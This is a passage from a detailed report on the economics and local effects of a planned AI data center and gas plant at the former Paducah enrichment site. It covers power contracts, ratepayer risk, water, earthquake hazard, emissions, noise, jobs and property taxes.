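| Minimum charge | Adders and transmission charges on at least 482 megawatts for the first six years, however little power it uses |
| Collateral for monthly bills | Twice the highest estimated monthly bill |
| Collateral for capacity | A full year's cost, unless TeraWulf pays in advance |
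| Emergency billing | Daily bills, due the next business day, if the amount owed exceeds the collateral for monthly bills |
| Upgrades | TeraWulf pays for any new facilities it needs |

The adders are redacted in the public copy, but TeraWulf (2026) gives rounded annual figures in a plan it filed with the state: more than $15 million for Big Rivers, more than $1 million for Kenergy, and more than $10 million for transmission. They total at least $26 million a year, or $156 million over the six years.

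TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual bill of about $233 million, or $55 per megawatt-hour at full use. The guaranteed charges are therefore only about 11% of the total. This is safe enough for Big Rivers because it buys less energy from the market if TeraWulf uses less.

The contract also lets Big Rivers cut power to TeraWulf's data center before homes and other ordinary customers, but only in the most severe of MISO's emergency stages, and only after cutting power to customers who already pay lower rates in return for interruptions. WEKU (2026) described a broader requirement, reporting that TeraWulf would have to reduce its use in any grid emergency with very high demand. At Paducah, the batteries could keep the computers running through a cut of a few hours.

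### The commission's TeraWulf decision

Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase do not appear to have filed a power agreement for the Paducah campus by early December 2026. The commission's handling of the TeraWulf contract is the best guide to how it will handle theirs when they do.

Big Rivers filed that contract on April 14, 2026. Kentucky law requires rates to be "fair, just and reasonable," and in May the Kentucky Public Service Commission suspended the contract for up to five months to investigate it, according to its case docket (2026). The state attorney general joined the case, and he and the commission's staff sent Big Rivers written questions. On July 27 the commission heard from residents at a local high school. The next day Big Rivers filed a joint motion for a decision on the written record, and the commission approved the contract on August 21.

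The commission found that the contract adequately protects existing customers and divides the risks appropriately. It concluded that TeraWulf would pay for its own service because the contract passes market and delivery costs on to it, according to a company announcement in tED Magazine's *Kentucky PSC Approves Power Agreement for TeraWulf AI Campus* (2026). The commission must also approve any amendment.

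Residents still feared higher bills, and a lawyer with an environmental group warned about regional transmission costs, according to Niemeyer's *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (2026). Five days after the decision, the commission opened an investigation into why utility costs are rising across Kentucky and how to make service more affordable, according to the Metropolitan Housing Coalition's *KY PSC Opens Investigation into Utility Affordability* (2026). A Paducah filing will therefore reach the commission while it is paying close attention to bills.

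### Why Paducah needs stronger terms

The TeraWulf contract is a good model for the first years at Paducah, when the campus will probably rely on the market for power, but a much weaker one for the years after 2032. Hawesville already has the transmission capacity it needs, and no one is building a power plant for it. At Paducah, someone has to recover the cost of a large gas plant even if the data center closes or uses far less power than planned.

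If the gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, the total would be $5 billion. At TeraWulf's implied price, the campus would pay about $870 million a year at full use. Collateral on TeraWulf's terms would equal two months of bills, or $145 million, which is about 3% of the plant's cost.

The public text of the TeraWulf contract sets no fixed fee for leaving early. If TeraWulf defaulted, Big Rivers could end the contract, draw on the collateral and seek direct damages. After six years, TeraWulf can reduce the amount of power it reserves, with at least 18 months' notice. The adder for each remaining kilowatt then rises, which makes up part of the lost income, and Big Rivers can resell the unused transmission capacity.

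Big Rivers would need more than this for a $5 billion plant, unless NextEra keeps the risk. If Big Rivers promised to buy the plant's output for 20 years, for example, Brookfield should owe a termination payment that starts near the plant's cost and falls as NextEra recovers it. A guarantee from Brookfield's parent company would also help, because data center developers often sign contracts through subsidiaries with few assets. It would be simpler for Big Rivers to pay NextEra only for power that the campus buys. NextEra would then have to find other buyers if Brookfield left.

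Big Rivers has had this problem before. It once sold much of its power to aluminum smelters, including the one at Hawesville. When the smelters stopped buying, the cooperative had to raise rates for its other customers, who are still paying off some of the costs.

### The steel-mill discount

The companies say the project will not affect local electricity rates. They cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the White House commitment that data centers will pay for the power and grid equipment they need. Don Gulley, the chief executive of Big Rivers, said that protecting existing members was the first of the cooperative's three principles for data centers, according to an article by Arnold (2026) for Kentucky's electric cooperatives.

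Big Rivers' contract with a Nucor steel mill in Meade County is a reason to check the details. Kentucky utilities adjust bills as fuel prices change, through a charge called the fuel adjustment clause. Big Rivers exempted Nucor from this charge and collected the money from other customers. Gulley estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, and the arrangement runs through 2031, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. Spread evenly over about 121,000 customers, that is

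$11,000,000 / 121,000 ≈ $91 a year each

although households that use little power would pay less and large businesses far more.

Big Rivers argues that it could not have attracted Nucor without the discount and that the mill's jobs and tax revenue were worth the cost. The mill employs more than 400 people, and its purchases have strengthened the cooperative's finances. Big Rivers also points out that the commission approved the contract in 2020. Gulley warned that an order to refund the money could force an emergency rate increase and damage the cooperative's credit.

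A large customer can help pay fixed costs that others would otherwise bear, so the economic argument has some force. But the commission's approval is a weak defense of the fuel exemption, because the commission had given no specific instruction allowing it. It is also unclear whether customers knew they were paying. The Kentucky Lantern, which first published the story, quoted the concerns of Byron Gary, a lawyer with the Kentucky Resources Council. He said the exemption might conflict with the commission's precedent, which requires customers on economic development rates to cover their variable costs. He also warned that regulators could miss similar terms in individual contracts with data centers.

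TeraWulf's contract also exempts it from the fuel adjustment clause, but other customers don't pay for its fuel because TeraWulf pays the market price for all its energy. The Paducah agreement could protect customers in the same way if it charges Brookfield for all the gas that NextEra burns on its behalf.

### How other bills could still change

A well-written contract can require Brookfield to pay for its own electricity, substations and local upgrades, but it offers less control over costs that reach customers through the wider grid. MISO divides the cost of some large transmission lines among many utilities. TeraWulf pays its share of these charges, and Brookfield presumably would too. But if the new load makes another regional line necessary, other customers may pay part of the cost.

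Higher demand can also raise market prices, particularly before the gas plant opens. If the campus raised the average wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour, a utility that buys a million megawatt-hours a year would pay another $1 million a year. Brookfield's contract does not provide for reimbursing that cost. Big Rivers' customers have some protection because the cooperative owns power plants and earns more from any surplus electricity when prices rise.

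The campus could also lower local bills. Once Big Rivers earns a set margin above its interest costs, it uses 60% of the excess to pay off old balances that customers would otherwise owe and returns the other 40% as bill credits. If all of TeraWulf's $15 million wholesale adder counted as excess, the credits would total $6 million a year, or about $50 per customer, and the remaining $9 million would reduce what customers owe later. The credit would be a little over half the average cost of the Nucor discount. Paducah's larger load could bring in more, but Big Rivers has not announced an adder for it.

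Governor Andy Beshear added another check in August 2026 with an executive order that asks data center developers to show that they will protect residential customers, pay their share of taxes and deal openly with local people. TeraWulf responded with a plan that gives rounded figures for the adders. The exact figures are still secret, and Big Rivers has asked the commission to keep them secret indefinitely because competitors could use them. If Big Rivers does the same at Paducah, customers will be able to see which costs Brookfield has agreed to pay, but they will have to rely on the commission and the attorney general to judge whether the price is high enough.

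## Water, earthquakes, air and noise

### How much water the project needs

The companies expect the data center and gas plant together to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day. Engineers designed the enrichment plant's water works for up to 30 million, so the project would need at most

5 / 30 ≈ 17%

of the old capacity. Greater Paducah Economic Development instead wrote that the project would use "20% less water" than that design figure, which would be 24 million gallons a day. The agency gives the 5-million figure in the same announcement, so it probably garbled the companies' phrase, "less than 20%."

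The site has used far less cooling water since enrichment ended, so 5 million gallons a day would still be a large increase over current use. The Ohio River can easily supply it. The agency puts the flow past the site at 130 to 190 billion gallons a day, and 5 million is about 0.004% of the lower figure. By contrast, a new data center in Newton County, Georgia, asked for 6 million gallons a day, more than the county had available, according to *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026).

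The companies do not appear to have said whether their figure is an average or a peak. The difference can be large for data centers that cool by evaporation, because they use most of their water on the hottest days. Some planned data centers may need up to 8 million gallons on such a day, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026).

### Closed-loop cooling

Brookfield plans a closed-loop system, which would reduce those summer peaks. It has not published the design, but such systems typically work like this:

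1. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the hottest chips and absorbs their heat.
2. Pumps send the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes into a second loop of water.
3. Fans outdoors blow air across coils that contain this water. In hot weather, chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool it further.
4. The cooled water returns to the heat exchanger and absorbs more heat.

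The same water circulates for years. In an evaporative system, some of it turns to vapor in a cooling tower, and each liter that evaporates carries away about 0.675 kilowatt-hours of heat. If Brookfield cooled 1,200 megawatts of computers entirely by evaporation, it would lose

1,200,000 × 24 / 0.675 ≈ 43 million liters a day

or about 11 million gallons, more than twice the companies' figure for the whole project. (The same calculation for the enrichment plant at its 3,040-megawatt peak gives about 29 million gallons, close to its design figure.)

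Closed loops save water but use more electricity. Dry coils, unlike evaporation, can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air, so the chillers have to do more of the cooling on a hot afternoon. If this added 100 megawatts to the campus's demand, a gas plant with cooling towers would evaporate about half a million gallons of water a day to generate that power, but the net saving would still be large.

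### The gas plant's share

The U.S. Department of Energy's op-ed *The Truth About AI Data Centers* (2026) cites closed-loop cooling to rebut the "misconception" that data centers use enormous amounts of water. That is a fair point about the data center itself. A closed-loop data center planned in Delaware is expected to use about 12.7 million gallons a year, plus 600,000 gallons to fill the loop, according to WHYY's *How much water do data centers use*. Its permit application allows for almost 20 million. Even at five times that figure, Paducah's data center would use less than 300,000 gallons a day.

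Nearly all of the 5 million gallons would therefore go to the gas plant. Here it helps to separate withdrawal, the water a plant takes in, from consumption, the part it doesn't return. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers typically withdraws about 250 gallons per megawatt-hour and evaporates about 200 of them. At full output, NextEra's plant would consume

2,000 × 24 × 200 = 9.6 million gallons a day

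and withdraw about 12 million. Either figure is well above what the companies expect for both facilities. They could meet their estimate if NextEra used air to condense some of the steam, but the plant would then produce less power in hot weather, when the data center needs the most. An older method, once-through cooling, consumes less but withdraws hundreds of millions of gallons a day and returns them warmer. Federal rules for new intakes make that method unlikely.

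NextEra is still studying where the gas plant's water would come from, according to the Paducah American Energy Hub. The 5-million figure is better read as a target than a forecast until NextEra chooses a cooling system.

### The old water works and the permits

The site's waterworks were still running in December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Site Evaluation Report for the C-611 Water Treatment Plant Ancillary Facilities*. TVA pumps river water from an intake at Shawnee through 36-inch lines to a 15-acre treatment plant southwest of the industrial area. Lime and ferric sulfate soften the water there, and solids settle out in large basins. Workers then filter and chlorinate the water that people will use.

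Some of the buildings date from 1942 and first served the Kentucky Ordnance Works. During an inspection in April 2021, staff found a leaking pump and standing water in the pump house basement, and the backup diesel generator there did not work. These are ordinary problems for an old plant, but the works have not had to supply close to their former output for more than a decade. Engineers would need to test the pumps, pipes and basins before a data center relied on them. The companies would also need agreements with TVA and DOE.

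The campus's staff will need drinking water, although its cooling systems won't. In 2023, the site's tap water contained more of two PFAS chemicals than EPA's 2024 limits allow, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE). DOE has until April 2029 to comply, and the first part of the campus could open before then. Site employees have received bottled water for more than 10 years.

Kentucky generally requires a permit to withdraw more than 10,000 gallons of water a day. The campus or gas plant would need a separate permit to discharge water into a creek or river, with limits on pollutants and often on temperature. Cooling towers concentrate the minerals in river water, and closed loops can contain chemicals that prevent corrosion. In 2024 DOE received violation notices for too much zinc at one of the site's outfalls and too much suspended material at another, so the state has reason to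 look closely at any new discharge.

### The New Madrid Seismic Zone

Paducah lies near the New Madrid Seismic Zone, a group of faults under parts of Missouri, Arkansas, Tennessee and Kentucky. At least three earthquakes with magnitudes between 7 and 8 struck there in the winter of 1811–1812.

*Seismic Hazard Assessment at the PGDP* (Wang and Woolery, 2007) estimates the earthquake danger to the enrichment plant. It places the New Madrid faults about 25 miles away and assumes they produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake every 500 to 1,000 years. These faults move no more than about 2 millimeters a year, compared with at least 20 for California's San Andreas Fault, so they produce large earthquakes much less often.

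Engineers express shaking as a fraction of gravity, g. At 0.25g, the sideways force on a rigid object is a quarter of its weight. Historical accounts suggest that the February 1812 earthquake produced 0.20g to 0.30g at the future plant site.

The table compares three estimates of earthquake shaking in the hard rock beneath the plant. The return period is the average time between earthquakes that produce shaking at least that strong.

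| Return period | Wang and Woolery (2007) | U.S. Geological Survey (2002) | Earlier study of the plant (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 0.09g | 0.08g | 0.10g |
| 500 years | 0.18g | 0.24g | 0.20g |
| 1,000 years | 0.29g | 0.55g | 0.38g |
| 2,500 years | 0.49g | 0.95g | 0.78g |
| 5,000 years | 0.62g | 1.24g | 1.15g |

A 2,500-year return period does not mean that the site is safe for 2,500 years. The chance of shaking that strong in any 50 years is

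1 − (1 − 1/2,500)⁵⁰ ≈ 2%

and in the 20 years covered by the $100 billion estimate it is about 0.8%.

### Why federal and Kentucky estimates differ

The three estimates are close at 250 years, but at 2,500 years the federal figure is nearly twice Wang and Woolery's. Wang and Woolery attribute the gap mainly to where they placed the faults, the smaller earthquake they assumed, and how quickly they expected shaking to weaken with distance.

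The two sides also disagree about how cautious builders should be. Researchers at the University of Kentucky point out that even if a magnitude 7.7 earthquake occurs, there is about an 80% chance that the shaking will stay below the federal 2,500-year figure. This is less damaging to the federal maps than it may appear. If such an earthquake comes every 500 years and exceeds the figure one time in five, the figure is exceeded once every

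500 / 0.20 = 2,500 years

which is what the return period means. The choice is between designing for a typical large earthquake and designing for one of the worst.

Under a building code from 2000, the shaking that buildings had to be designed to withstand was about 30% stronger in Paducah than in San Francisco (Wang, *Seismic Safety Regulations in Western Kentucky*, 2006). The Kentucky Geological Survey later argued that federal earthquake hazard maps seriously overstate the hazard and hold back the region's economy (University of Kentucky, *USGS Maps for Central U.S. Overstate Earthquake Hazard in Western Kentucky*, 2016).

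DOE paid for Wang and Woolery's study and had an interest in lower numbers, because the high ones made it hard to get a landfill permit. But a panel of six outside experts reviewed the work and agreed that the federal 2,500-year figures were conservative. They also concluded that any reasonable estimate for the plant would be subjective. In 2012 the regulators accepted 0.33g at the surface for the landfill's design, according to *Landfill Design Ground Motion at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Wang and Carpenter, 2024).

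Paducah has the higher earthquake hazard of DOE's two former enrichment sites in line for data centers. *Review of earthquake hazard assessments of plant sites* gives 1,000-year ground accelerations of 0.32g for Paducah and 0.08g for Portsmouth.

### Soft ground

About 100 meters of sediment lie between the plant and hard bedrock. Earthquake waves slow down and usually grow as they enter soft ground. But in strong shaking, the soil deforms enough to absorb some of the energy, which can reduce the peak acceleration. In the 1999 study, the peak fell from 0.80g on rock to 0.51g at the surface. A 2010 study of a single large earthquake found a much smaller reduction, from 0.36g to 0.33g.

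Sediment also favors certain rhythms. If waves travel through it at 400 meters per second (an illustrative speed), its natural period is

4 × 100 / 400 = 1 second

Shaking at that pace has less effect on a low, stiff building than on a tall exhaust stack, a transmission tower or the water in a large tank. Shaking can also make loose, wet sand behave like a liquid. The silt at Paducah contains scattered pockets of sand, so the builders need to drill test holes under each major structure.

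Better measurements may settle some of this. Kentucky scientists already use a vertical line of instruments at the plant to study how the sediment changes shaking, and in spring 2026 they installed another 25 sensors there, according to WKMS's *Researchers tracking seismic data near Paducah site* (2026). These mostly record small earthquakes, which are an imperfect guide to how the ground would behave in a large one.

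### What design can do

Consider an evenly loaded server rack 7 feet tall and 2 feet wide. If nobody bolts it down, it starts to tip when the sideways force reaches

2 / 7 ≈ 0.29g

which is within the range that the site may have experienced in 1812. Anchoring the rack is cheap, and builders can put especially valuable equipment on platforms that move with less force than the floor. Coolant pipes need flexible joints wherever they pass between structures that can move separately.

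Battery containers also need strong anchors and enough space between containers to keep a fire in one from spreading. The usual protections for gas lines are welded steel pipe, flexible connections and valves that close automatically. Substations are harder to protect because some of their insulators are brittle.

Building codes are mainly meant to prevent deaths, so a data center could meet the code and still be out of service for weeks. Wang and Woolery recommended designing ordinary buildings for 0.27g on hard rock and important ones for 0.50g. Brookfield could choose the higher level to protect its equipment. But a large earthquake might also damage the gas pipelines, power lines and TVA's water intake, which Brookfield does not control, and the batteries would last only a few hours.

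Storms are a more frequent threat. In December 2021 a tornado devastated Mayfield, about 25 miles south of Paducah. A data center can have a sturdy building, but its coolers and transformers usually stand outdoors. The site is 3.5 miles from the Ohio River, so runoff may be a bigger problem for the campus than river flooding. If roofs and pavement cover 240 acres, 4 inches of rain would produce about 26 million gallons of runoff. No published study appears to give the campus's tornado or flood risk.

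### Carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides

The gas plant's emissions depend on its efficiency and how much it runs. At 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, burning natural gas releases about 0.345 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the plant ran at full output 90% of the time, it would emit

2,000 × 8,760 × 0.90 × 0.345 ≈ 5.4 million metric tons a year

or about as much as 1.2 million typical American cars. A coal plant would emit more than twice as much for the same electricity. The estimate leaves out leaks from wells and pipelines. If 1% of the gas escaped, the methane would add roughly a tenth to the plant's warming effect over a century.

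The campus would also cause emissions before the gas plant opens. It could use roughly 35 million megawatt-hours of grid power by then, which would add about 16 million tons at an illustrative rate of 0.45 tons per megawatt-hour.

Nitrogen oxides are more of a local concern because they help form smog and fine particles. They form when a flame is hot enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air. Modern turbines limit this by mixing fuel and air before burning them. Ammonia and a catalyst can then turn most of the nitrogen oxides left in the exhaust into nitrogen and water.

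NextEra's plant would emit about 380 tons of nitrogen oxides a year with a catalyst that cuts their concentration to 2 parts per million, a common standard for new plants of this kind. It would emit about 1,700 tons a year at 9 parts per million, which good turbines can reach without a catalyst. Both totals are above the 100 tons a year at which federal rules generally treat such a plant as a major source.

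NextEra would therefore need a construction permit from Kentucky's air regulator. In areas that meet federal air standards, the applicant must use the best available controls and model how the new pollution would combine with pollution from existing sources, which include the Shawnee coal plant. The modeling depends on where NextEra builds its plant, and it hasn't chosen a site. The prevailing wind comes from the south-southwest, so it would often carry the exhaust toward the river and Illinois.

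Brookfield may need its own air permit if it installs backup diesel generators. These normally run only during tests and power failures, but a campus this size could need hundreds. The companies do not appear to have said how many they plan to install, or whether the batteries would replace some of them.

### Noise and light

Dry cooling may make the campus louder because it needs more fans than evaporative cooling. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels. Each doubling of distance lowers the level by about 6 decibels, so a facility that produces 60 decibels at 1,000 feet would produce about 36 at 3 miles, before counting trees, ground and weather. A listener might still hear that on a quiet night. Heath, Grahamville and Kevil are all within 3 miles of DOE's property line, though not necessarily of the campus.

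People near other data centers have complained about constant noise. Residents of Wolfe County, in eastern Kentucky, describe an industrial hum from one that they say has operated for nearly three years (Searcy, 2026, *What's it really like living by a data center*). xAI's campus near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi is closer in size to the planned Paducah campus. It has about 2 gigawatts of power capacity and generates electricity on site from gas, and its noise may be reaching dangerous levels for neighbors (Eggers, 2026, *Noise pollution from data centers is coming*). NextEra's permanent gas plant could be quieter if it has good enclosures and silencers, but smaller temporary turbines before 2032 would raise a similar concern.

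The companies promise to model the data center's noise before construction, test it afterward and monitor it during operation. They promise modeling for the gas plant too, along with any further measures NextEra finds necessary. They have not published results for either. They say both facilities will meet all applicable noise limits, but this protects residents only if those limits are strict enough. A useful study would include low-frequency sound, which travels far and passes easily through walls, and the combined noise of the campus, the gas plant and the new enrichment plants.

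Much of the data center's land is now open and used for hunting and fishing, so building there would change it considerably for visitors and wildlife, although Greater Paducah Economic Development notes that the land has been zoned for heavy industry for decades.

The plans for lighting are vaguer. In the project's fact sheet, the companies promise to evaluate both lighting and noise through "detailed acoustic modeling." Acoustic modeling can't predict light, so Brookfield would need a separate lighting study. Brookfield could limit glare with shielded, downward-pointing lamps that are dimmed when nobody is working outside.

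## Jobs, taxes and local politics

### What the job figures cover

DOE and the companies expect the data center, gas plant and batteries together to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, but they have not published a breakdown. A modern gas plant of this size usually needs several dozen workers, and batteries need very few, so most of the permanent jobs would be at the data center.

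Like the $100 billion, both figures are estimates for the first 20 years, according to the Paducah American Energy Hub's website. The 8,000 construction jobs could therefore mean 8,000 people working at once at the peak, or 8,000 job-years (one person working for one year), which would average only 1,600 workers if most of the work takes five years.

Commonwealth Economics' *Potential Kentucky Data Center Sites by Region* (2026) allows a rough check of the 8,000 figure. It models a 400-megawatt AI campus that takes two years to build, with 2,800 to 3,400 temporary jobs each year. Paducah's data center would be 4.5 times as large, which scales to 25,200 to 30,600 job-years, or roughly 5,000 to 6,100 jobs a year over five years. A peak of 8,000 jobs is therefore plausible, although the study's range probably includes some jobs at suppliers and local businesses. If the companies mean 8,000 job-years,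 the figure is low for a project this large.

The same model has 200 permanent employees, which would scale up to 900 at Paducah. The companies' estimate of 600 seems realistic because it is lower, even though it includes the power equipment. At the model's average wage of $105,000, 600 people would earn $63 million a year, but the companies have promised only that the jobs will be "high-paying."

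The companies have made no binding public commitment to meet any of these numbers. None of DOE's four criteria for choosing an offer concerned local employment. Global Laser Enrichment's $98.9 million package of tax breaks and other incentives depends on the company meeting investment and job targets, according to West Kentucky Star's *Global Laser Enrichment formally announces the scope*. Brookfield could accept similar conditions in a lease or tax agreement.

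### Why so much money creates so few jobs

The table compares the campus with the two planned enrichment plants and with the campus in the Commonwealth Economics model. General Matter's job estimate comes from WKDZ's *Plans Announced For $1.5B Uranium Enrichment Facility*.

| Project | Permanent jobs | Investment | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah AI campus | 600 | $100 billion over 20 years | $167 million |
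| 400-megawatt model campus | 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
| General Matter | 140 | $1.5 billion | $11 million |
| Global Laser Enrichment | 240 | $1.76 billion | $7 million |

The figure of $167 million per job exaggerates the difference, because the $100 billion may include several generations of computers. At the model's cost per megawatt, Paducah's data center would cost $18 billion to build, or $30 million for each of the 600 jobs. That is still about three times General Matter's figure per job.

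Most of the money goes into chips, electrical equipment and cooling, which run with little human attention. Software monitors the machines from a central control room, and technicians replace failed parts, inspect the cooling system and respond to alarms. Commonwealth Economics estimates that a 400-megawatt campus needs about 100 people for this work and another 100 for security, major repairs and upkeep of the buildings and grounds. Customers use the computers over fiber-optic lines, so the campus doesn't need a large shipping department.

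The enrichment plant was also highly automated for its time, but it employed more people relative to its electricity use than the AI campus would. USEC had about 1,200 employees there in 2012, twice the number expected at the campus, which would use a similar amount of power. The cleanup now employs most of the roughly 1,400 people at the site. The 980 permanent jobs promised at the campus and the two new enrichment plants combined are fewer than USEC had in its last full year of production.

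In April 2026 Craig Clymer, McCracken County's judge-executive (its elected chief executive), predicted "several thousand" permanent employees at the projects planned around the site, according to KBSI's *‘Energy Park’ project could make Western Kentucky a national energy hub*. The companies' estimates do not add up to that many unless his figure includes cleanup workers or unannounced projects.

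New employees and suppliers would also spend money locally. In the Kentucky model, 200 direct jobs support another 213 to 330 across the state. At the same ratio, Paducah's 600 direct jobs would support about 640 to 990 more, some of them in Louisville or Lexington. Industry studies have claimed 3.5 extra jobs for each data center job in Virginia and about five in Georgia. The Kentucky ratio is a better guide for Paducah because Virginia and Georgia already have many technology companies and specialist contractors.

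### Construction workers, housing and wages

The companies do not appear to have set a target for local hiring. McCracken County has about 68,000 residents, so it could not supply 8,000 construction workers by itself. Suppose that 30% of them live within commuting distance. The other 5,600 would need somewhere to stay, and if they shared two to a unit, they would fill

5,600 / 2 = 2,800 apartments, hotel rooms or trailers

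With a peak of 3,000 workers, the number would be 1,050.

County officials raised housing as a constraint even before DOE chose the AI project. At a meeting in January 2026, they discussed acquiring land or offering incentives to builders, according to Citizen Portal's *McCracken County officials hail DOE-related projects as potential job and revenue drivers* (2026), a machine-written summary. But most of the demand would last only a few years. Meeting the construction-phase demand for 2,800 units with permanent houses would provide far more housing than the 600 permanent employees need, and some of those employees already live in the area.

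A housing shortage would affect tenants first, through higher rents. Landlords, hotels and restaurants would gain, then lose much of the extra business when construction ended. Temporary housing with its own water and sewer connections would limit both effects. The region handled a bigger building boom in the 1950s, but that is weak evidence that it could handle this one comfortably.

Wages for electricians, pipefitters and equipment operators would probably rise. General Matter has begun clearing its land and hopes to enrich uranium by the end of the decade, according to West Kentucky Star's *Site work has begun at DOE site*, so its construction would overlap with Brookfield's. Higher pay would help these workers but raise costs for homeowners, small contractors and the cleanup.

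Most evidence on wages from other states covers people who work in data centers. In Georgia, their average pay rose 64% between 2010 and 2020, to $128,700, while average private-sector pay rose 35%. Those figures are little help in estimating what a Paducah electrician would earn, or whether a raise would cover a higher rent.

### Can cleanup workers move to the campus?

Some workers could move into the new jobs fairly easily. Electricians, mechanics, pump operators and security staff have skills that a data center and a gas plant need. Radiation technicians and people trained to handle UF6 are a better match for the enrichment companies. So are workers with federal security clearances, because enrichment technology is classified. A commercial data center would not normally require a clearance, though a tenant with government contracts might.

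April Ladd, who leads DOE's work at the site, has said that the new companies will provide jobs for the "current and future Paducah workforce." DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065, so most cleanup workers don't urgently need another employer. Brookfield and NextEra are more likely to compete with DOE's contractor for them. If the campus paid better, the contractor could lose people who know the old buildings well just as it prepared to demolish those buildings.

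Training new people would ease that competition, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. Someone who started in early 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032, when construction should be ending. A course for data center technicians can be much shorter. The companies, unions and local colleges do not appear to have announced an apprenticeship program or course for the campus, or a project labor agreement, which sets wages and hiring rules before construction starts.

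### Taxing private property on federal land

DOE pays no local property tax on its land. Being on federal land does not generally exempt private buildings and equipment from tax, and Kentucky also usually taxes a company's lease of exempt property. There are exceptions, including for some projects financed with government bonds. Brookfield's campus could therefore produce tax revenue even though DOE would still own the land.

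Kentucky's state property tax is $0.45 per $100 of equipment value and $0.103 to $0.109 per $100 of real estate, according to NetChoice's *Hyperscale Data Centers Could Deliver Hundreds of Millions in Tax Revenue* (2026). Counties, schools and special districts add their own rates. McCracken County set a rate of $0.013 per $100 on equipment outside Paducah to support the local college, according to Citizen Portal. Even that small rate would raise $1.3 million a year on $10 billion of taxable equipment.

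The partners have promised new tax revenue but have not published an estimate. The table gives a rough one by scaling figures for other Kentucky data centers to 1,800 megawatts, assuming that revenue grows in proportion to power capacity. TeraWulf's estimate for Hancock County comes from *Some KY schools and local governments eye a data center tax windfall* (Niemeyer, 2026).

| Basis | Original estimate of local taxes | Scaled to Paducah, per year |
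|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, 482 megawatts | $22 million in the first year | $82 million |
| Model campus in southwestern Kentucky, 400 megawatts | $290 million over 12 years | $109 million |
| Model campus in western Kentucky, 400 megawatts | $338 million over 12 years | $127 million |

These sources are optimistic, since TeraWulf wants support for its project and NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, commissioned the Commonwealth Economics study. But even half the lowest figure would be a lot of money for McCracken County, where all the existing property would raise about $49 million a year at an illustrative local tax rate of $0.70 per $100 of assessed value.

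Local public services should cost much less than that, since 600 employees would not bring many children into the schools. Loudoun County, Virginia, reportedly collects $26 in taxes for every $1 it spends on services for data centers, and Prince William County collects $13. Both counties have large clusters of data centers, and their economic development agencies helped commission the study that produced these ratios. Neither ratio includes effects on residents, such as noise or higher rents.

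### The $100 billion and the tax base

Greater Paducah Economic Development compared the $100 billion investment with the assessed value of all existing property in Paducah and McCracken County, about $7 billion. The investment is about 14 times as large, but that does not mean the county will collect 14 times as much property tax.

The $100 billion is spread over 20 years, while a tax assessment measures the property's value on one date. A server bought in 2028 and scrapped in 2033 will never be on the tax rolls at the same time as its replacement. Some of the money may also go to things that are not taxable property, such as services or interest. If NextEra put the gas plant or batteries in another county, the tax on them would go to that county.

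Servers also lose value quickly. Suppose Brookfield or its tenants install $10 billion of computers, which lose a fifth of their original value each year. The table uses the same local rate of $0.70 per $100, and its last column shows what the county and schools would receive if they agreed to accept 30% of the normal tax.

| Year | Taxable value | Normal local tax | Payment at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
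| 1 | $10 billion | $70 million | $21 million |
| 2 | $8 billion | $56 million | $16.8 million |
| 3 | $6 billion | $42 million | $12.6 million |
| 4 | $4 billion | $28 million | $8.4 million |
| 5 | $2 billion | $14 million | $4.2 million |

NetChoice argues that the tax base "keeps renewing itself" because operators regularly replace hardware, which is true if they spend as much each time. But Google expects to spend $3.5 billion to $7 billion on replacements every six years at its planned data center in Montgomery County, Missouri, according to ABC 17 News. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the roughly $24.5 billion in equipment planned for the first phase, a figure from KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026).

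A school board that hired teachers based on the first year's revenue could face a large deficit by year five. Replacing 20% of the computers every year would make the income steadier. Kentucky's school funding formula also reduces state aid as a district's taxable property grows, so the local schools would not keep the full benefit of the new revenue.

Greater Paducah Economic Development also expects the county to benefit from sales tax on the project's electricity. Kentucky's sales tax goes to the state, and counties can't levy their own. The agency may have meant the 3% school tax on electricity. On the $870 million a year that the campus would pay for power at TeraWulf's implied price, that tax would raise

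$870 million × 0.03 ≈ $26 million a year

This income would be steadier than tax on the computers, because electricity use doesn't fall as the machines age.

### How the revenue could disappear

In 2024, Kentucky created a data center sales tax exemption that can last up to 50 years, according to The Lexington Times' *As data centers move into Kentucky*. At the state's 6% rate, exempting $10 billion of equipment would save buyers $600 million. The cost falls on the state budget, so McCracken County could support the exemption without losing much of its own revenue. Brookfield does not appear to have announced whether it will apply.

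A dispute over whether data centers count as manufacturers is a greater threat to local revenue. Kentucky exempts manufacturing machinery from local property taxes and manufacturers' energy from the school utility tax. Mark Sommer, a Louisville tax attorney who has represented a data center developer, argues that data centers also make a product by processing data. He cites the legislature's tax breaks for cryptocurrency mining and has asked the state attorney general for an opinion.

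If a court agreed, the $70 million in the first row of the table would fall to zero, and the schools would lose most of the $26 million from electricity. Niemeyer reports that Jason Bailey, director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a progressive think tank, calls this a loophole "you could drive a Mack truck through." Sommer's argument stretches the ordinary meaning of manufacturing, but the amount at stake gives developers good reason to try it. Kentucky's association of school superintendents wants lawmakers to settle the question so that districts know what to expect.

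Industrial revenue bonds are another way to reduce property tax. A local government issues bonds and becomes the legal owner of the property, then leases it back to the company. The company's lease payments repay the bonds. Taxpayers don't owe the debt, but the property leaves the tax rolls because a government owns it.

Google's Missouri project shows how large such a deal can be. Montgomery County approved up to $100 billion in bonds and a 25-year tax break on the equipment. Under the proposal, Google would pay 30% of the normal tax on equipment and the full tax on its buildings, worth about $13.4 billion. Even at the reduced rate, the county could collect much more tax than before. The decision is harder to defend if Google would have built there anyway.

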